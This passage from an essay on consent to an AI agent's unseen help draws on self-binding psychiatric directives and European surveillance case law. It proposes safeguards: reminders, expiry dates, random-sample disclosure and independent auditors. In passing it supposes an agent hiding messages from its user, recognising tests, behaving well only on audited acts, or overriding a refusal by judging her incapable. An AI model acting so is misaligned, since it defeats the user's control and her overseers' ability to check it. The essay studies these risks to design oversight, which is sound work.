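| Gives everyone $250 | $1,000,000 | $250 | $999,750 |
| Tops you up to $1 million, whatever you do | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Gives everyone $1 million | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

The large gift helps far more than the top-up but leaves more of the result up to you. The table's last column is about how much control you had. A reader's comment under *Free to Optimize* objects that the AI's help should be measured by asking what you would have made without it. The $250 was trivial by that measure, but the measure doesn't cover control.

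If you work, you receive $250 and end up with $1 million in both of the first two rows, so even a complete record of the AI's acts wouldn't tell you which AI you had. You would need to know its policy. Because the policy determines whether people's own efforts count, they have a reason to vote on it even if nothing the AI does is secret. Nadia might authorize an AI that clears her week before an exam but reject one that makes sure she passes whether or not she studies.

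Yudkowsky himself proposes that the AI improve the rules of the world and then leave individual lives alone. He got the idea from courts, which follow earlier decisions partly so that people can predict the law and plan around it. He expects people to pray to anything that resembles a god, but nobody asks gravity to make an exception for their airplane, because people know how gravity works and that it doesn't adapt to them. *31 Laws of Fun* describes stable rules that are chosen well at the start, are the same for everyone, and put no pressure on individual lives.

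Suppose the AI made it impossible for a car to hit anyone hard enough to kill them. Nadia could learn this rule and cross the road accordingly, whereas she can't plan around an AI that sometimes delays her train. She could also check every application of the rule, which meets Bovens's demanding standard of transparency. One of the readers wanted government help to work the same way, preferring fixed benefit rules to an official who decides case by case what each person deserves.

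Another reader worried that rules good enough to replace a guardian would be too complicated to understand. Somebody answered that an AI that understands people could require the rules to be comprehensible. That would limit how good the rules could be, but the limit seems worth accepting.

The proposal doesn't remove the need for consent. Lena would have to live under the new rules too, and "chosen well at the start" leaves open who chooses and whether their grandchildren may choose again. But these are familiar problems of lawmaking, and people can oppose a rule much more easily when they can see it.

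Fixed rules also leave some people without help, since accidents the rules don't cover will still happen. Yet people would get a good deal of help without noticing it. Hardly anyone who drinks tap water thinks about cholera, although anyone can find out how the water company treats the water. People don't notice such help because it is ordinary, and it doesn't depend on anyone staying ignorant. But general rules can't provide help that fits one particular person. Nobody could learn from a rule about exams that Nadia relies on her study group, so she would still need someone like Paul to know that, or to ask.

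## What withdrawing consent to unseen help would require

If Nadia tires of her arrangement with Paul, she can tell him to stop, and he should stop. Some psychiatric patients, by contrast, write a self-binding directive (also known as a Ulysses contract) while they are well, asking their doctors to treat them during a future episode of illness even if they refuse treatment then. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, patients can't revoke such a directive in the circumstances for which they wrote it.

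These patients can see the treatment they are refusing, so it isn't unseen help. But under the directives, doctors and lawmakers must decide when a later refusal ends an earlier agreement, and any long-lasting authorization raises the same problem.

### A plan for the next manic episode

Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues (2026), in *Ulysses looks back*, describe how a woman they call Jessica made and used a directive in London. Jessica is a widow in her fifties with two dependent children. She has bipolar disorder, which causes episodes of mania and depression. When manic, she sleeps little, spends a lot of money and invites strangers into her life, and she knew she might also refuse to go to hospital. She was about to start a new job and didn't want to lose it to another episode.

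In August 2021 she completed a document asking for hospital admission if she became "psychotically manic". It described how she talks and behaves when she has lost mental capacity, meaning the ability to make the decision in question. A doctor who had never met her could use this description to recognize the change.

More than a year later she became manic. At first she supported the plan, but as she got worse she rejected it and said she had written it while depressed. This was partly true, because the clinicians had postponed a drafting meeting when they noticed her low mood. But the document included her own note that she had since recovered and a psychiatrist's assessment that she had capacity when she wrote it.

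Jessica's directive had no legal force of its own. Two doctors and a specialist mental health professional had to agree that detention was necessary, and they could take the directive into account. They detained her. Almost a year later, when she was well, she said that professionals should follow the wishes she expresses in that state. She kept the self-binding part of the directive and added a request that police attend only if necessary, because the assessment at her home had frightened her.

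Jessica's case shows that someone can reject a directive when ill and endorse it again afterwards, but not how often this happens. The researchers chose her partly because her experience was so clear and she was keen to publish it. The case also shows how easily a directive can fail. At least 13 professionals dealt with her during the crisis, but only two used the directive in planning her treatment, and both worked in teams that included psychiatrists from the research project.

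### What people with bipolar disorder think

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a survey sent to the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK, which 932 people with the disorder completed in late 2017. One question was whether it is a good idea to state that you want your care plan followed even if you no longer agree with it during an episode. Of the 932, 77% said yes, 10% said no and 13% were unsure.

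The researchers then studied the reasons that 565 respondents gave in their own words. Of these respondents, 82% were in favor. This is higher than the 77% overall because people who were unsure seldom explained themselves.

| Reason or concern | In favor (463 people) | Unsure (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts my thinking | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| My thinking can still be valid when I'm ill | 2% | 14% | 40% |
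| It could harm my rights or dignity | under 1% | 19% | 40% |
| It would be hard to write or apply | 14% | 97% | 51% |

One supporter, who already gave staff permission to detain them, said this "gives back the power to me". An opponent enjoyed being manic, got a lot done in that state, and expected psychiatrists to press for treatment anyway. Another feared being bound forever to a plan that a controlling family might exploit.

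The support is probably weaker in the wider population. Only 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, and they were mostly white, female and well educated. The question began with the statement that some people think the idea is good. Its wording also left out detention and forced treatment, so some of those who agreed may have imagined something milder.

Supporters were more likely than opponents to know from experience what detention is like (36% compared with 25%). An earlier analysis of the survey, *Why have I not been told about this?*, found more interest in self-binding among people who had received compulsory treatment and among those who trusted mental health services. It seems right to offer directives to people who want them, without assuming that everyone with the disorder does.

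### Dutch and English law

The Netherlands has had rules for self-binding directives since 2008. The current ones are in Officiële bekendmakingen's *Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg* (2018), the Dutch law on compulsory mental health care. The patient and the responsible clinician write down

- the circumstances in which the patient should receive compulsory care;
- what care this may include, and for how long at most;
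- when it must end;
- how long the directive remains valid;
- which relatives or friends to contact.

An independent doctor or another approved expert must certify that the patient has capacity. Changing or withdrawing the directive requires the same steps, so a patient who has lost capacity can't cancel it.

Before doctors can act on the directive, a judge must authorize the treatment and a second, independent psychiatrist must review the case (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025, *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*). Under the Dutch law, this psychiatrist must be independent of the care provider and must not have treated the patient in at least the past year.

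These safeguards take time. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023) report in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* that authorization can take more than four weeks, although a main purpose of the directives is to start treatment early. A Dutch interview study, also titled *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, reports that few patients have written a directive and that clinicians rarely provide compulsory care based on one.

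The Mental Health Act 2025, which became law that December, introduces a weaker measure in England and Wales, the advance choice document. Under the part of the Act titled *Help and information for patients*, a person with capacity can write down their decisions, wishes or feelings about being in hospital for mental health care. The document applies if they later lack capacity on the matter. Health bodies must arrange for people to get information about these documents and help writing them.

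According to NHS Providers, clinicians must "have regard" to the document and give a reason if they don't follow it. Jessica could use one to ask for admission but couldn't compel anyone to admit her. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026) notes that patients still have no statutory right to such a document, although a parliamentary committee had recommended creating that right. In May 2026 the official text of the section, *Advance choice documents*, still marked it as not yet in force. The law firm Hempsons' *The Mental Health Act 2025* mentions a suggestion that the whole Act could take up to ten years to implement.

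### When a later "no" counts

By the reasoning behind these directives, a later "no", even an unwise or irritable one, counts unless the person has lost the capacity to decide. Suppose Nadia snaps at Paul on the Wednesday before her exam, "Whatever you're doing, stop it." He may think she is only nervous and will thank him on Sunday, but he should stop, because a nervous person can still decide whether she wants help. She doesn't have to give a reason or know which act she is objecting to.

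Nadia could try to bind herself in January by saying, "If I tell you to stop in exam week, ignore me." Jessica had good grounds for doing this because she had been through several episodes, knew how her judgment changed, and could describe the signs. Nadia knows only that she gets snappish. She might reasonably ask Paul to wait a day in case her mood passes, as the owner of the alcohol cupboard in Pettit's example asked a friend to do. A longer delay would be riskier than it is with visible treatment, because she couldn't see what Paul was doing in the meantime.

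Somebody must also judge whether she still has capacity, and it shouldn't be Paul. He may have his own reasons for wanting to continue. Even if he doesn't, the mistake that makes his help harmful can also make him dismiss her complaint. If he wrongly believes that her study group exhausts her, he will take her anger about missing it as a sign of exhaustion. An AI could likewise keep extending its authority by sincerely concluding that its user lacked capacity.

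Outsiders have weaknesses too. The Dutch procedure is slow, and most of the professionals who saw Jessica didn't use her plan. A sensible compromise is to let the helper stop on its own judgment but require an outsider's agreement before it continues after the person says "no". An unnecessary pause would mean a few phone calls for Nadia, but it could mean losing her job for Jessica, so psychiatry also needs outsiders who can decide quickly. Dwang in de zorg's *What is the Compulsory Mental Healthcare Act?* explains that a mayor in the Netherlands can order compulsory care in a crisis.

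The "thank you" theory, published by Stone and Stromberg in 1975 and discussed by Stephenson and colleagues, holds that forced treatment can be justified if the patient needed it, lost and regained capacity, and approves of it afterwards. Jessica's approval is persuasive because it matches what she asked for beforehand. If Nadia approves after years of unseen help, the help itself may have shaped her opinion, whereas an objection would come despite any such influence. Psychiatrists have reason to doubt some refusals, but with unseen help the approval is usually what needs checking.

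### Complaining about something one can't see

Nadia may have nothing definite to complain about. People who suspect the state of secretly listening to their phone calls have the same problem, and European judges have dealt with it for decades.

In *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a German system of secret surveillance. Officials could intercept communications for up to three months, then had to apply again to continue. They had to stop immediately once the surveillance was no longer necessary, and tell the person afterwards, as soon as this wouldn't defeat its purpose. An independent commission decided whether to notify the person.

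In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the Court reviewed its earlier decisions on secret surveillance. It had ruled against states that never told people they had been watched and so left them without a practical way to seek redress. But it had accepted the British system, which didn't require notice, because a special tribunal could hear a case from anyone who suspected surveillance, even if the authorities had told them nothing.

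Zakharov had neither protection. Russia never notified people whose calls it intercepted, and its courts rejected his complaint because he couldn't prove that it had intercepted his. The European Court of Human Rights called this burden of proof "virtually impossible to satisfy". Northeastern University School of Law's *European Court* (2016) explains that the European court heard his case without such proof because the system could affect anyone with a mobile phone and Russian law offered no relief to people who suspected interception. Russia said that prosecutors supervised the surveillance, but their reports were secret. The European court held that the government had to show, with examples, that the supervision worked.

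Giving notice afterward suits Paul's help because each exam week ends. If the help never ends, Nadia needs something more like the British tribunal. She could ask an independent checker, "Is my agent keeping to what I agreed?" without pointing to a particular act. The checker could answer "yes" without revealing whether the agent had done anything that week. The checker should regularly publish how many complaints it received and how many it upheld, so that she has a reason to believe the answer.

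Nadia should also be able to get the full truth on request. Her agent keeps things from her for her own benefit, so it has no good reason to refuse if she would rather know than have the benefit. A state, by contrast, may need to hide surveillance from a suspect because he might destroy evidence.

Under Article 7(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that relies on someone's consent to use their personal data must make it "as easy to withdraw as to give consent". The Dutch law also makes withdrawing a directive as hard as making one, but making one takes meetings and a certificate. Nadia authorized her agent with a single sentence, so a single sentence should be enough to stop it. The GDPR rule covers only personal data, but the principle seems right for help in general too.

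### Six requirements for an unseen AI helper

These cases suggest what Nadia would need in order to withdraw her consent to the agent that manages her email and calendar.

1. She needs a reminder that the authorization is still in force, because she can't withdraw an agreement she has forgotten. The reminder should come on fixed dates, such as the first of every month, so that its arrival doesn't reveal that the agent has just done something. The difficulty is that she may start to ignore it, or may start looking for signs of help whenever she reads it. Sending it outside exam weeks would reduce the second problem.

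2. She needs evidence to judge the help by. But the more of the agent's acts she sees, the less unseen help she has left. A random sample, which she sees later, is one way to limit this.

3. She needs a way to say stop that the agent doesn't control. Her agent has permission to hold back any email that can wait. It could hold back the monthly reminder in perfectly good faith, or a message from the checker. A switch in her phone's settings would avoid this, but somebody has to run the switch, and the company that sells the agent would rather keep her as a customer.

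4. She needs proof that the help has stopped, because a quiet inbox looks the same whether the agent is hiding messages or nobody has written. The best proof is to remove the agent's access to her email instead of just telling it to leave the email alone. She could also test it. Suppose the agent has been holding back one unimportant message in three, and a friend sends her ten of them after she has withdrawn. If the agent were still working as before, all ten would arrive only about 2% of the time, since (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.017. However, a capable agent might recognize the test and let those messages through. If it acted throughout the world, as Tegmark's AI does, there would be no single permission to remove.

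5. The agreement needs an expiry date, so that if she does nothing, the help ends. German surveillance orders lasted three months, and the Dutch directives have a fixed term. Circumstances change as well, and after a bereavement Jessica had to update the people to contact in a crisis. An expiry date can be inconvenient, because the agreement might lapse the night before an exam. It would be better for it to expire after each exam season. To avoid renewing it out of habit, she could first look at a sample of the agent's acts.

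6. She needs a rule about effects that nobody can undo. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make the earlier use of someone's data unlawful, and withdrawal can't reverse what has already happened to Nadia either. The agent can deliver a newsletter late. It can't do the same with an invitation to apply for a job by Wednesday. So it should ask her first about anything it couldn't put right by the end of exam week. This is hard to apply because almost everything has some permanent effect. If the agent moves a dentist's appointment, she may meet different people in the waiting room. The rule has to cover losses she would plausibly care about, and the agent will sometimes misjudge what those are.

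### Showing her a random sample

Suppose the agent does 200 things for Nadia in a year without telling her, and ten of them harm her. After each exam season, a lottery decides which acts she hears about. If each act has probability *p* of being drawn, independently of the others, the chance that all ten harmful acts stay hidden is (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

| Chance of revealing each act | Average number revealed in a year | Chance of missing all ten harmful acts | The same, if she recognizes only half the harmful acts she sees |
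|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 60% | 78% |
| 10% | 20 | 35% | 60% |
| 20% | 40 | 11% | 35% |
| 50% | 100 | 0.1% | 6% |

Ten disclosures a year would hardly disturb her, but she would probably miss all the harm. Forty would probably reveal some of it, but she would hear about something almost every week if she got them one at a time. A low rate is more likely to reveal harm over a longer period. With ten harmful acts every year, the 5% lottery would miss all of them for three years only 21% of the time. But it would miss a single disastrous act 95% of the time. The sixth requirement protects better against such an act.

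The lottery can be much more efficient if it reveals a larger share of the riskier acts. Suppose that 40 of the 200 acts affect Nadia's dealings with other people, and that all ten harmful acts are among them. Revealing half of those 40 would produce 20 disclosures a year and miss all ten harmful acts only 0.1% of the time. Revealing 10% of all 200 acts would produce as many disclosures but miss all ten 35% of the time. In practice nobody knows for certain where the harm is, so she should also see a few acts of other kinds.

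The calculation assumes that the agent records everything it does and doesn't choose what she sees. Somebody else should therefore run the lottery, and only after the agent has recorded its acts. If the agent knew beforehand which acts would be drawn, it could behave well on those and do as it liked on the rest.

The alternative is an independent auditor who sees all 200 acts and tells Nadia only if something is wrong, which leaves the help unseen. Even if the auditor has only a 30% chance of recognizing each harmful act, independently of the others, the chance of missing all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, which is lower than with the 20% lottery.

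The argument's weak point is the word "independently". An auditor who doesn't know that Nadia relies on her study group could see the agent postpone it ten times and think each decision reasonable. The auditor would miss all ten acts for the same reason, while Nadia would recognize the problem as soon as she saw one. But the auditor would be much better than Nadia at noticing that the agent had broken a rule, left something out of its records, or repeatedly favored its maker's products. The auditor would also have to read a great deal of her private correspondence.

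Nadia would be safest with both an auditor and a small sample to review herself. The auditor could run the lottery and check that the records are complete and the agent is keeping to the rules. Nadia could use the sample to see whether the help suits her. If she could have only one, I would choose the auditor for an agent that handles money or might have divided loyalties, and the sample for an agent whose main risk is misunderstanding her.

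### Withdrawing after years of help

Suppose the agent has managed Nadia's whole inbox for five years when she tells it to stop. The next morning she finds 300 messages, can't tell which of them matter, and turns the agent back on by lunchtime. She was free to withdraw her consent, but doing so was too hard in practice.

When a user withdraws consent, the agent should stop hiding what it does at once, but it could keep sorting her messages openly if she wants. She could then take the work back gradually, perhaps starting with her calendar. She should set the pace, because the agent could always find some reason to think she wasn't ready. She should also be able to try a month without the help and then resume it, since people are more willing to stop if they know they can start again.

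Making the help visible doesn't work if the benefit depends on her not knowing. If the agent has kept her evenings free of worry by hiding worrying emails, sorting them visibly won't have the same effect. She has to choose between staying calm and knowing about the emails, and if she chooses to know, the agent shouldn't secretly restore the calm.

Other people may have adjusted too. After several exam seasons, Nadia's mother may ask Paul before she phones, even in August. If Nadia ends the arrangement and Paul just stops making requests, her mother could keep asking him first out of habit. So Paul has to tell the people he involved that the arrangement is over. An AI that had made arrangements with hundreds of other people's assistants would need to do the same.

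### One person withdrawing in a shared world

Even if Nadia withdraws consent to all unseen help, Paul's agent may still move the plumber's visit from Tuesday to Thursday to suit Paul, which gives her a free Tuesday she didn't ask for. It would be unreasonable to forbid this, so her withdrawal should cover acts meant to affect her, but not the side effects of helping someone else. It should also cover attempts to reach her through other people. Otherwise, an agent that could no longer calm her down could ask Paul's agent to do it.

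Lena, who voted against the national AI, can't move out of its reach. She shouldn't be able to end its protection against accidental nuclear launches, because everyone else would lose that protection too. But she should be able to end whatever the AI does to her individually, while the shared protection continues until the next vote.

She should also be able to complain without proving that the AI has done anything to her. The European Court heard Zakharov's case because the Russian system could reach any mobile phone user, and this AI could reach anyone. Lena should be able to complain even though she never agreed to the help, since she has even more reason than Nadia to ask what the AI is doing.

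Leaving Lena alone would still be difficult. To avoid steering her by accident, the AI would have to know which jobs she is applying for, who her friends are and which bus she takes. A company with a do-not-call list, by comparison, needs little more than the phone numbers of people who don't want to be called.
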